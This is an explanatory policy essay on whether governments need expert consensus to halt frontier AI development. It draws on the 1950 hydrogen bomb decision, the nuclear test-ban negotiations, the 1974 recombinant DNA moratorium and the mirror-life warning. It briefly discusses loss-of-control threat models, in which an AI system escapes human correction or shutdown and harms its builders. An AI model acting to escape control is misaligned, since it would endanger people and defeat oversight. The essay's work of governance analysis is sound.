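# Expert consensus and government power to halt AI development: lessons from other technologies

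## The argument that a halt to AI needs expert agreement

Since 2023, researchers, company employees and members of the public have repeatedly called for artificial intelligence (AI) development to stop or slow down. Many of them fear loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. The concern is mostly about frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, and the models that will follow them. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) single out AI that automates AI research as a likely driver of the danger. This process, in which AI systems design and train their own more capable successors, is usually called recursive self-improvement.

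A halt is a stop to AI development or operation that a government enforces, either temporary (a pause) or open-ended (a shutdown). A voluntary moratorium is a stop that researchers or companies choose without a legal requirement. In a slowdown, development continues at a deliberately reduced speed. Advocates in 2026 call this "pacing".

Calls to slow or halt AI are often treated as the same demand, but they differ a good deal. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Over 30,000 people signed it, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026). If the companies had complied on their own, the result would have been a voluntary moratorium. The more than 1,200 AI company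 employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 made a milder request. They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down, in case that ever becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). Even a binding legal limit may fall short of a halt. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a cap on training compute would not stop progress, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models under the cap.

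### The 2023 proposal

In 2023 a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people concerned about AI risk write, asked AI researchers what properties a hypothetical AI system would have to show before they agreed that all AI development should stop. The contributor wanted at least 70 percent of researchers to agree on an answer. Halt criteria are properties of this kind, which people agree in advance would justify a halt if they appeared.

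The author saw two uses for them. Laboratories could try to build small, harmless "toy" systems with the agreed properties, and so perhaps show that a more powerful system would be lethal before anyone had made one. The other use is political, and the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. It may turn out that AI development has to stop completely.
2. That can only happen with the help of governments.
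3. Governments will probably not act unless experts agree that someone is building a system lethal to humans.
4. Agreement of that kind takes time.
5. So researchers should start working towards it now.

The 70 percent figure measures support for stopping development *if* a system had these properties, while step 3 requires agreement about a system that exists or soon will. Presumably the first kind of agreement is meant to speed up the second. If researchers have already accepted the conditional when a laboratory reports a system with these properties, they only have to argue about whether it has them. It is uncertain whether researchers could accept the conditional in advance, and commenters worried that the criteria would be too vague or that everyone would carry on as before until a system met them.

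The author tried to collect answers in a follow-up post, *‘AI Emergency Eject Criteria’ Survey*, but readers warned that only people already steeped in arguments about AI risk would fill in the form. Nobody answered a later question about the results. The 70 percent is therefore one person's proposed target, not a finding about what researchers think.

### Why governments might wait for experts

Step 2 has gained support since 2023, some of it from inside the companies. Signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" acknowledge that no single lab can afford to stop alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma each party does better by pressing on whatever the others do, although all of them would prefer a collective stop. A company that observes a voluntary moratorium by itself mainly gives up its place to competitors.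 (This is also a convenient thing for a company to believe.)

The post offers no argument for step 3. Several considerations make it plausible, though they are not equally strong.

One argument for step 3 is that officials mostly cannot judge the technology for themselves. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a forty-member body that the UN General Assembly established in 2025, found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models. This finding supports step 3 less than it first appears to, because a halt would depend above all on the United States and China, whose companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, and the panel says the expertise to evaluate models is found where AI is built. Still, much of that expertise is presumably inside the companies that a halt would stop, so an official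 in Washington would have to look elsewhere for a disinterested opinion.

A halt would also have many drawbacks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by people who favour a halt, lists several: the world would forgo useful AI capabilities, the United States would give up its technological lead, and industry and financial markets would bear losses. A government that accepted these drawbacks on the advice of a few researchers, and turned out to be wrong, could not defend its decision by pointing to expert agreement, as it could if most of the field had supported a halt.

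A legislature also has to write down what it prohibits, and a court reviewing the prohibition will want to know what it is based on. General caution is not enough for either. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI regulation, objects that the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should guard against serious harm before they are certain of it, gives little guidance about what specifically to regulate because it is premised on uncertainty. Existing law already relies on specialists for such specifics. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, cites the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to test them with tools "reflecting the state of the art", and somebody has to determine what the state of the art is. But a law can need specialists to fill in its details without needing most of them to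 agree before it is passed.

The last consideration is rivalry between states. Garekar (2026) reported in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown in September 2026 because he sees AI leadership as a contest with China. Roussel and colleagues model when such a contest could end in a moratorium. Two states each choose to race towards superintelligence (AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly all cognitive tasks) or to pause. A safe win is worth 1, racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and *C* is the harm from losing control, measured on the same scale. The full model also includes the leader's head start, the size of the winner's advantage and uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

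A much simpler calculation shows the mechanism. Take two evenly matched states and suppose that the loser gets nothing. If both pause, each has an even chance of an eventual safe win, which is worth 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, suppose that it wins for certain unless control fails. Its expected payoff is then

0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × *C*

and this drops below 0.5 once *C* exceeds about 2.3. So a state will stick to a mutual pause if it thinks losing control is more than about twice as bad as winning is good. If its advisers put the risk at 5 percent instead of 15, the threshold for *C* rises to 9.

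In a model like this, the outcome depends on what each government believes. Experts can influence those beliefs, but both governments have to believe them. Roussel and colleagues describe one region of their model in which the leading state pauses out of fear and the laggard races to overtake it. In another region, both states believe strongly enough in the danger that they would rather pause together, but they don't trust each other not to cheat.

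### What the experts would be agreeing on

Expert consensus is agreement of a large majority of the relevant specialists on a stated proposition. In arguments about AI the proposition has a way of going missing, and at least three candidates are in circulation:

- Future AI could be catastrophic.
- A system now being built is dangerous.
- A halt would reduce the danger.

The argument in the 2023 post depends on agreement that a system now being built is dangerous, but most of the agreement people cite to support it is about future AI in general. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Hundreds of researchers signed it, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The executives' companies went on building frontier models, so the executives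 evidently did not think that signing implied anyone should halt.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study of 272 experts by the Delphi method, in which a panel answers in rounds and members can revise their views after seeing the group's. The experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. These estimates resemble what step 3 requires, but an outcome could count as catastrophic on financial losses above $100 billion alone, and the experts assessed categories of risk, not particular systems. Some documents with "consensus" in the title concern none of the three propositions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), for example, summarises what researchers agree should be studied.

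Whether a halt would help is another separate question. Somebody can believe that a system under construction is dangerous and still oppose a halt, perhaps because the work would move to less careful developers. People can also support a pause while thinking catastrophe unlikely, since cutting the risk from 5 percent to 4 may justify a five-year delay. Finke considers asking an expert council to compare the likelihood of human extinction with and without limits on AI over a period such as 25 years. This is the right sort of question, but governments could reject the answer without disputing the science. They might care more about mass unemployment than the council does, or be more willing to take risks.

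### Surveys, signed statements and panels

Once the proposition is fixed, someone still has to find out whether experts accept it. Only a survey could show 70 percent agreement, because it also counts the experts who disagree. Its result depends on who is asked, who answers and how the questions are worded.

A signed statement is useful in politics because it has exact wording and public names, but it doesn't show what share of experts support it. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, has 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. Most of the signatories cannot be AI specialists, and the total doesn't show how many specialists read the text and declined to sign. "Pacing the Frontier" is better evidence of expert opinion because its signatories work at the leading AI companies, but it doesn't count their colleagues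 who did not sign.

An assessment panel is a body of experts appointed to report what is known, agreed and disputed on a question. The usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). According to Bommasani, governments and organisations nominate experts, and the chosen authors try to reach agreement through debate, without voting. Where they fail, they express the remaining uncertainty on a standard scale of likelihoods. Governments then review the summary line by line, but the scientists can veto changes that misstate the science. The International AI Safety Report, the closest AI equivalent before the UN panel, has similar rules on dissent. Under principles the UK government (2024) published, the report's writers work towards consensus and may note the views of those who still disagree.

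Bommasani nevertheless argued, before the UN panel began work, that the field had ways to produce and summarise evidence but no real process for *forming* a consensus. The panel partly fills that gap. Its members describe their 2026 report as a broad consensus that no member has to endorse on every point. Four of the forty members hold their main jobs at large US technology firms, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* treats as a threat to the panel's independence. The panel's mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it, so it could report that a system is dangerous but could hardly tell governments to halt AI development.

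Panels may also play down extreme risks. Critics say the IPCC's reports do this because authors can most easily agree on expected outcomes with numbers attached. Bommasani finds that AI experts are most divided about extreme risks, so an AI panel could work exactly as its founders intended and still say little about the one danger that would justify a complete halt.

### What would count against the claim

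An early objection is that step 3 sets an absurdly high standard. In one forum exchange, a critic argued that policymakers should ignore calls to shut down AI until established researchers agreed on the danger. Another participant replied that almost no policy meets that standard, since governments make decisions about the minimum wage, urban planning and pandemic prevention without scientific consensus on any of them. The critic conceded that approximate consensus would be enough, but said that a demand to stop a major industry should meet a higher standard than ordinary policy. Both seem to have a point. Step 3 still holds in a looser form, in which governments want substantial expert agreement, and want more of it for more drastic measures.

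Others would shift the burden of proof. In the 2023 post, critics of AI have to show that it is dangerous. Colbourn (2023), in *Timelines are short, p(doom) is high*, wanted a global stop until there is consensus that AI is *safe*. The signatories of the *Statement on Superintelligence* want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and ...", along with strong public support. When experts are split, development continues under the first rule and stays forbidden under the second. But reversing the burden does not remove step 3, because a government would still have to impose the prohibition while experts were divided.

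A government might have to act before experts agree. The UN panel warns of an "evidence dilemma", in which proof arrives too late to be useful. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that as hardware spreads and algorithms improve, governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to.

History can test the post's claim that expert consensus is *necessary* for a halt. A single case in which a government imposed a halt while specialists disagreed would refute the strict form of this claim and at least weaken the hedged form that the post makes. The halt would have to require a large sacrifice, since governments often ban things on thin evidence when they give up little by doing so. The post's claim differs from the hope, common among people who work on building agreement, that consensus is *sufficient*, so that governments will follow once the experts agree. Cases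 in which experts agreed and no halt came would refute that hope but not the post's claim.

*Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, a 2022 forum post, argued that even plain signs of danger from AI would do little to change how governments act. A reader replied with a list of threats that had led the US government to take strong action, including the September 11 attacks, the Y2K computer bug, unsecured Soviet weapons (through the Nunn-Lugar programme) and asteroids. The government acted on the Y2K bug and asteroids before any disaster had happened. However, none of these cases required a government to shut down a profitable industry.

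## The hydrogen bomb: unanimous expert advice overruled in 1950

In October 1949 the US government's most influential nuclear advisers unanimously opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. Three months later President Harry Truman decided to go ahead. A federal agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), controlled all American work on nuclear weapons, so Truman could have stopped the bomb's development in the United States with a single order, without having to compel an industry.

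An atomic bomb releases energy by fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as those of uranium. A hydrogen bomb, known in 1949 as the "super", uses a fission bomb to heat deuterium, a form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fuse. Deuterium is cheap and designers can keep adding it, so the explosion has no natural upper limit. Physicists had discussed the idea since 1942, but in 1949 nobody knew how to make one work.

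The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, about three years earlier than American officials had expected. On 5 October Lewis Strauss, one of the five commissioners of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), proposed an intensive programme to build the hydrogen bomb, and the physicists Edward Teller, Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez soon lobbied for one too. At Strauss's request, the question went to the AEC's General Advisory Committee, nine scientists and engineers chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime Los Alamos laboratory. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, later wrote in The New York Review of Books that the committee's advice on technical matters had almost always been decisive.

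### What the committee agreed on

Eight of the nine members of the General Advisory Committee met on 29 and 30 October 1949. In their report (General Advisory Committee, 1949), they estimated that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years, though only a full test could show whether a design worked. The bomb would probably be some hundreds of times as powerful as existing ones and would devastate hundreds of square miles, so nobody could confine its use to military targets. No member would endorse developing it with high priority, and all agreed that an all-out effort would be wrong "at the present moment". The members did not oppose nuclear weapons as such, since in the same report they recommended more atomic weapons for battlefield use and said the country might need to produce more fissionable material.

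The members disagreed about what the United States should promise and set out their views in two annexes. Oppenheimer, James Conant and four others wanted to renounce the bomb regardless of what the Soviet Union did, writing that "a super bomb should never be produced". They thought the danger to mankind wholly outweighed any military advantage and that the bomb might become a weapon of genocide. They argued that American work on the bomb would not deter the Russians from building one, and that if the Russians ever used it, the United States could retaliate to comparable effect with its large stock of atomic bombs. They also hoped that American restraint would set an example.

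The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, used harsher moral language but proposed a weaker commitment. They called the bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted the president to say publicly that it was wrong to begin developing it, while inviting other nations to join a pledge not to build such weapons. They believed the pledge could work without inspectors, because a country close to having the bomb would need to test it and existing instruments would very probably detect the test. According to the main report, some members thought the American promise should depend on the Soviet reply. In 1954 testimony, reprinted in Polenberg (2002), *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, Fermi said his position was that "one should try to outlaw the thing before it was born".

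### How Truman decided

The Atomic Energy Commission split three to two. In its memorandum *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (1949), which reached Truman on 9 November, three commissioners opposed development "at this time". Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach Moscow secretly about controlling weapons of mass destruction and, if that failed, to build the bomb as long as the military agreed. All five accepted that the Russians could probably develop it about as fast as the United States. They also told Truman that several scientists had become "missionaries for the project" while equally distinguished people opposed it.

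Truman then asked Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson and AEC chairman David Lilienthal for a recommendation. While they deliberated, advocates of the bomb wrote to the president and Johnson. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) called sole Soviet possession of the weapon "intolerable", said that American restraint would not stop others from developing it, and judged that these considerations decisively outweighed any moral objection. According to *H-Bomb, Decision to Build*, they also complained that scientists exceeded their jurisdiction by advising on strategy. This complaint had some basis, since much of the committee's case concerned world opinion, deterrence and morality, on which physicists have no special authority.

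Lewis Strauss (1949), in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, wrote that the United States must be as completely armed as any possible enemy, and that "a government of atheists" was unlikely to give up the bomb on moral grounds. He also disputed the commissioners' warning that perhaps ten of these bombs could dangerously pollute the earth's atmosphere, writing that studies since then had put the number at many hundreds.

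By 19 January Truman had decided that the Joint Chiefs' position made sense. His three advisers brought him their recommendation on 31 January, in a meeting that lasted seven minutes. In Bundy's account, which comes from Acheson's assistant and is probably second-hand, Truman asked whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb, everyone nodded, and he said that in that case the United States had no choice.

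The public announcement, in the Truman Library's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), was muted and said the AEC would "continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. Formally, the government had only decided to find out whether the bomb was feasible, but the officials who drafted the recommendation doubted that it could stop there. In a passage quoted in the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, they warned that a successful test would greatly increase the pressure to produce and stockpile the weapon. In March Truman secretly ordered an all-out effort, and the United States tested its first true hydrogen bomb in November 1952.

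### A panel or a field

The unanimous advice came from eight of the committee's nine members. The ninth, Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe. He had written to Oppenheimer beforehand that he deplored the prospect of a large effort but could not conclude that the country should refrain from it. Outside the committee, specialists openly disagreed. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) describes how the debate split a previously tight-knit community of nuclear physicists and chemists.

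Individual scientists also changed their minds often. Oppenheimer and Fermi recommended thermonuclear research during the war and turned against the super in late 1945. By early 1947 Fermi was again urging work on it, and he continued to do so until October 1949. Oppenheimer and Conant, despite some doubts, supported the AEC's efforts from 1947 until shortly after the Soviet test. Strauss used this history in his letter, quoting a 1945 recommendation by a panel that included some of the committee's current members.

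Secrecy kept most specialists out of the discussion, so it is hard to say what they would have concluded. Newspapers carried no substantial account until mid-January. Committee members kept their advice confidential, and Rabi later regretted that they had left the lobbying to the other side. The case is therefore only partial evidence against the hope that governments will follow experts once the experts agree. Truman overruled his official panel, but he had also heard that distinguished scientists were on both sides.

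### Why agreement about the danger favoured building

Scientists on both sides did agree that the bomb was probably feasible and would be enormously destructive. This agreement mostly helped the advocates.

Senator Brien McMahon, in *Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President Truman*, saw a contradiction in the advisory committee's reasoning. He argued that if the super would accomplish no more than existing weapons, there was no reason to single it out for objection, and if it was a wholly new order of destruction, its military role would surely be decisive. By his figures, an attacker would need about 143 fission bombs to match one super that destroyed 1,000 square miles. He concluded that catastrophe was "all but certain" if Russia got the super first.

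The committee's position was more coherent than McMahon allowed. A weapon can be far worse for civilians than existing bombs and still add little to a country's military strength, if few targets are large enough to need it. McMahon reported the argument that Moscow and Leningrad covered only about 120 and 110 square miles, and that ordinary atomic bombs could destroy both. He answered that the list of targets would grow, and that hydrogen bombs could also destroy fleets, airfields and armies. On the weapon's military value, a president would naturally listen to the Joint Chiefs before a committee of scientists.

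Truman's advisers most feared a Soviet monopoly on the hydrogen bomb, and the more destructive the weapon, the worse that monopoly would be. Warnings about the bomb's power were therefore also reasons for the United States to have one, unless something restrained the Soviet Union too.

Americans mainly feared what an enemy would do with the hydrogen bomb, whose danger, in Strauss's words, "does not reside in its physical nature but in human behavior". Warnings about loss of control of AI are different because an AI system that escaped control could harm the country that built it. A government convinced of that danger might stop even if its rival carried on. Officials who hear only that the system would be powerful are likely to reason as Truman did, and current arguments about competition with China follow much the same reasoning.

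### Whether an offer to Moscow could have worked

Bundy thought that Truman chose correctly between building the bomb and renouncing it unilaterally, but complained that nobody showed him a third option. Fermi and Rabi had proposed something close to a thermonuclear test ban, in which each side would promise not to set off such an explosion and would monitor the other from outside its borders. Research on paper could have continued. No record shows that anyone asked the two physicists to elaborate. Once a country had tested a hydrogen bomb, it would be too late to prevent the weapon. Bundy did not claim that Stalin would have accepted the ban.

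Stalin would probably have refused to reciprocate American restraint. By June 1948, according to sakharov.space, a Soviet institute had a theoretical group designing a hydrogen bomb that included the young Andrei Sakharov. Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint as a trick or a weakness to exploit. The historian David Holloway, who worked from declassified Soviet documents and interviews with the scientists, also doubted that Stalin would have reciprocated, citing his "malevolent and suspicious personality" (as summarized in Amok Dispatch, a book catalogue).

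The physicist Herbert York asked what the United States would have lost by holding back if the Soviet Union had gone ahead. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), he judged that the committee had been basically correct. *What If Truman Hadn't Ordered the H-bomb Crash Program?* (Wellerstein, 2012) sets out his scenarios. The Soviet Union tested a bomb with some fusion in August 1953, but it yielded 400 kilotons, less than the largest American fission bomb, and nobody could scale the design up to megatons. York supposed that this test would have set off an American crash programme, leading to a true hydrogen bomb in 1955 or 1956. In his most probable scenario, the Soviet Union would have built its own well after that, because its scientists would not have learned from the American test of 1952 that such a bomb was possible. In his worst case, both countries would have built one at about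 the same time. Either way, the United States would have had a large lead in fission weapons, with 3,057 against 200 in 1955.

Wellerstein finds this mostly convincing, but points out that Teller and Stanislaw Ulam devised the working design in 1951 as part of the crash programme, and might not have done so without it. Bundy accepted York's technical argument but rejected his political one, because no president could have escaped blame for an apparent Soviet breakthrough. On this evidence, an offer would probably have failed, but making one would have carried less military risk than Truman's advisers thought.

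Even if the Soviet Union had accepted, it would have remained uncertain whether a Soviet test could be detected. The AEC believed that it could detect the first Soviet thermonuclear test. McMahon agreed that the blast of a full-sized super would be hard to miss, but said he had been told that distant instruments would not detect the deuterium and tritium after the explosion.

### Agreement that a ban could be checked

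Early in 1958 President Eisenhower's National Security Council had a panel of government specialists, the Ad Hoc Working Group (1958), study whether a halt to nuclear tests of every kind was technically feasible. All the panel's members endorsed its report, but in the time they had, they could not agree on whether a halt would be a net military advantage or disadvantage to the United States.

The Conference of Experts, which met in Geneva in July and August 1958, had a similarly narrow task. Scientists from the United States, Britain, France and Canada worked with scientists from the Soviet Union, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Romania to determine how one country could detect another's nuclear tests, while the decision to stop testing was left to their governments. They agreed on a network of roughly 170 land stations and ten ships to detect pressure waves in the air, radioactive debris, radio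 signals and tremors in the ground. The network would have a good chance of detecting explosions as small as about five kilotons, a third of the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Inspectors would visit sites where instruments could not distinguish an underground test from an earthquake.

The day after the conference ended, Eisenhower offered to suspend testing. By early November the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had stopped testing and were negotiating a permanent ban. The moratorium, which no treaty required, lasted until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961.

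The experts' agreement also partly broke down. American scientists studied new data from underground explosions in late 1958 and concluded that the conference had been too optimistic about distinguishing such explosions from earthquakes. Soviet negotiators resisted reopening the question, and the talks turned into a long dispute about inspections. By early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union would allow three. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 avoided the problem by leaving out underground tests and banning only those in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could monitor the other without inspectors.

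Expert agreement about detection was not enough to produce this treaty. Public alarm about fallout and the fright of the Cuban missile crisis also gave the leaders reasons to want one. But Fermi and Rabi's proposal had failed because neither government would rely on the other's word, and the experts had now addressed that problem. If scientists agree that they could detect cheating on certain kinds of test, a president can stop those tests without having to trust the rival. Agreement that a weapon is terrible gives him no such assurance about what the rival will do. Both countries already had hydrogen bombs by then, and they went on developing new warheads through underground tests.

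How far this applies to AI depends on what inspectors could observe. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and notes the objection that AI is digital and difficult to detect. A ban on training certain models would therefore need experts to work out how to detect violations, as the Geneva conference did for nuclear tests, and their task would be harder than detecting explosions.

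## Recombinant DNA and mirror life: scientists who called for a halt to their own work

The physicists who opposed the hydrogen bomb had to persuade a president, because the government controlled the work. Biologists have twice called for a halt within their own field. In 1974 a group of American molecular biologists asked colleagues worldwide to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms, and they did. In 2024 an international group said that nobody should build bacteria out of mirror-image molecules, which some of its members had hoped to do. According to the 2023 forum argument, AI development can stop only with governments' help. The 1974 moratorium is the best-known example of researchers stopping without that help, although their pause was short and narrow.

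### The letters of 1973 and 1974

By the early 1970s, biologists could cut DNA at chosen points, join pieces from unrelated species and let bacteria copy the result. The biochemist Paul Berg combined DNA from a cancer-causing virus with bacterial DNA and planned to put it into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared that the altered bacteria might escape from the laboratory and talked him out of the experiment, according to AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*.

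In June 1973 scientists at a Gordon Research Conference, a small specialist meeting, heard about new recombinant DNA experiments and voted to send a letter about them to the National Academy of Sciences. The meeting's chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, wrote the letter, which *Science* printed that September. They warned that some hybrid molecules might be hazardous to laboratory workers and the public, acknowledged that nobody had established a hazard, and asked the academy to appoint a committee.

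The academy turned to Berg, who met a handful of colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in April 1974. Eleven scientists signed the resulting appeal, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), which *Science* published on 26 July. They asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two types of experiment. The first type might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second joined DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They asked colleagues only to think carefully before starting a third type, which linked ordinary animal DNA to bacterial DNA.

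They wanted the deferral to last until researchers had better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to keep the molecules from spreading. They asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, to consider appointing a committee to oversee experiments on the hazards and write guidelines. They also called for an international meeting early the next year. Time's *DOOMSDAY*, a magazine report on the affair, mentions only one precedent, from 1939, when a few physicists asked their colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that might help Germany.

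### Agreement that nobody knew the risk

The signatories wrote that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk". *E. coli* exchanges genetic material with other bacteria, some of which cause disease, so a new piece of DNA could plausibly spread among bacteria, people, animals or plants with unpredictable effects. But the signatories had almost no data on whether this would happen or how much harm it would do.

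The committee's members may have been less worried privately than the letter suggests. AI Impacts quotes Berg recalling in 2015 that they believed the experiments "probably had little or no risk", but that nobody could say the risk was zero. Berg was speaking forty years later, knowing how things had turned out, so his account may understate their worry in 1974, though it fits the letter's wording.

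The signatories therefore agreed on a much weaker claim than the forum argument requires, since that argument needs experts to agree that a system is lethal. The weaker claim was enough because they asked for so little. A biologist who thought the danger was tiny could still accept a wait of some months, especially if the field would use the time to learn more, but would probably not have accepted a permanent ban on the same grounds.

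Even so, some objected. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA and had signed the 1974 letter, later warned colleagues that they were putting off research because of "unknown and unquantifiable dangers", according to Zadeh's *The Doomsday Organism*. Watson also said he would rather eat grams of the standard laboratory strain containing recombinant DNA than be licked by a neighbour's dog.

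### Why the moratorium held

Nobody had legal power to enforce the moratorium. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records that many scientists protested but that everyone observed it.

The moratorium was easier to achieve because few people had to be persuaded. The methods were new, and the scientists who had mastered them mostly knew one another. A biologist who broke the moratorium could gain credit for the work only by publishing it, which would have revealed the breach. Several signatories ran the leading laboratories. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had developed the basic method for copying foreign genes in bacteria, so by asking their rivals to wait, they also gave up part of their own lead.

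AI Impacts describes a case in which researchers called for restraint in other people's work. Some researchers who search for extraterrestrial intelligence wanted a pause on sending messages into space, in case hostile aliens picked them up. The people who wanted to send messages largely ignored these concerns at first, and the field still had no agreed rules after several conferences.

Money probably mattered as well. NIH was the main funder of American research in this area, and the letter had addressed part of its appeal to the NIH director. No NIH rule forbade the experiments yet, but few biologists would have wanted to explain to their main funder why they had gone ahead.

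The moratorium also had an end in sight. It lasted seven months, from the letter in July 1974 to the conference it had called for. Rival laboratories can all pause for seven months without anyone losing much. It is doubtful that they would have paused for five years, since in that time new laboratories would have learned the methods, and some would have felt no obligation to the people who signed the letter. Because all these conditions were present together, the case cannot show which were necessary.

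### Asilomar and the 1976 rules

In February 1975, about 150 scientists from several countries met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Lawyers attended too, and the organisers invited twelve journalists, possibly because they feared being accused of a cover-up so soon after Watergate.

The participants agreed that most of the research could resume under strict precautions, but that experiments with highly pathogenic organisms or toxin genes should remain off limits. They proposed to match the precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. These included physical barriers, such as sealed rooms and filtered air, and biological ones, such as strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. People with quite different estimates of the risk could then agree on how to conduct particular experiments instead of arguing about whether to proceed at all.

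NIH issued its rules in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment and prohibited a few kinds of experiment. The rules applied to institutions that took NIH money, but a company that paid for its own research had no legal duty to follow them.

The historian Susan Wright and other critics have argued that the organisers of Asilomar narrowed the agenda to suit themselves. The agenda left out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings, and covered only laboratory safety. That made recombinant DNA a technical problem that molecular biologists could claim to solve on their own, and kept out people who might have asked whether anyone should do the research at all. Berg replied that the organisers had set those subjects aside deliberately, because they had only a few days and applications to human beings still seemed remote, whereas laboratories were waiting to start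 experiments. Both accounts can be true. A wider agenda would probably have prevented agreement by the end of the week, but people raised the omitted questions the following year in a forum the organisers did not control.

### Cambridge and Congress

In 1976 Harvard University planned a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for recombinant DNA experiments that required the second-highest level of containment. Harvard's biologists were openly divided, and the Nobel laureate George Wald was among the opponents. After public hearings that summer, the city council voted for a three-month moratorium on experiments at the two highest levels, and later extended it. A review board of local residents, none of them specialists in the field, spent months questioning scientists on both sides. In January 1977 it recommended that the work go ahead under the NIH rules with some extra safeguards. In February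 the council passed an ordinance that made these requirements binding on everyone in the city, including private companies.

The council stopped research while biologists disagreed, which is evidence against the strict claim that a government needs expert consensus to halt research. It is weak evidence, because the council asked only two universities, Harvard and MIT, to give up part of one field for about seven months while the same experiments continued elsewhere. Still, the residents on the board proved capable of judging the biologists' dispute.

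Members of Congress introduced bills in 1977 to extend the NIH rules to private laboratories. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted to give the task to an independent commission. Universities and biologists, including some who had asked for the moratorium three years earlier, lobbied hard against the bills. They had better evidence by then. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, specialists concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not readily turn into an epidemic pathogen. None of the bills passed. NIH began relaxing its rules at the end of 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed no special approval. Berg said in 2007 that the committee had overestimated the risks, but that caution had been sensible without data.

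The biologists judging the evidence for relaxing the rules also had more to lose from regulation in 1977 than in 1974. Stanford University had applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the moratorium, and in 1976 Boyer co-founded Genentech, one of the first companies to use it. The evidence was nevertheless good, and later experience supported it.

### The warning about mirror life

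Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like left and right hands. The two forms contain the same atoms joined in the same order, but one cannot replace the other. All known life makes its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed building blocks. In a mirror organism, every such molecule would be reversed. Evolution could not produce a mirror organism from existing life, because it proceeds in small steps and all the molecules would have to change together, so one will exist only if somebody makes it.

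Nobody has created a mirror organism. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, working in nine countries published a warning in *Science* with a 299-page technical report. The article, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), put the ability to create such organisms at least a decade away. Most of the group had at first doubted that the danger was serious, and several had a long-term ambition to create mirror bacteria. Kate Adamala, the article's first author, belonged to a team that received about $4 million in research grants in 2019 to work toward that goal. She told Zadeh that the change of mind was "very gradual".

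Some of the impetus came from outside the field. Ornes reports in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that the biosecurity staff of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, suggested looking into the risks. In 2019 the foundation began funding biosecurity work by Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who became one of the 38 authors. The foundation, since renamed Coefficient Giving, also supports the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which organises much of the discussion. It gives high priority to threats to humanity's long-term survival, which helps to explain why anyone commissioned a thorough risk assessment of an organism that does not exist, but does not make the biology wrong.

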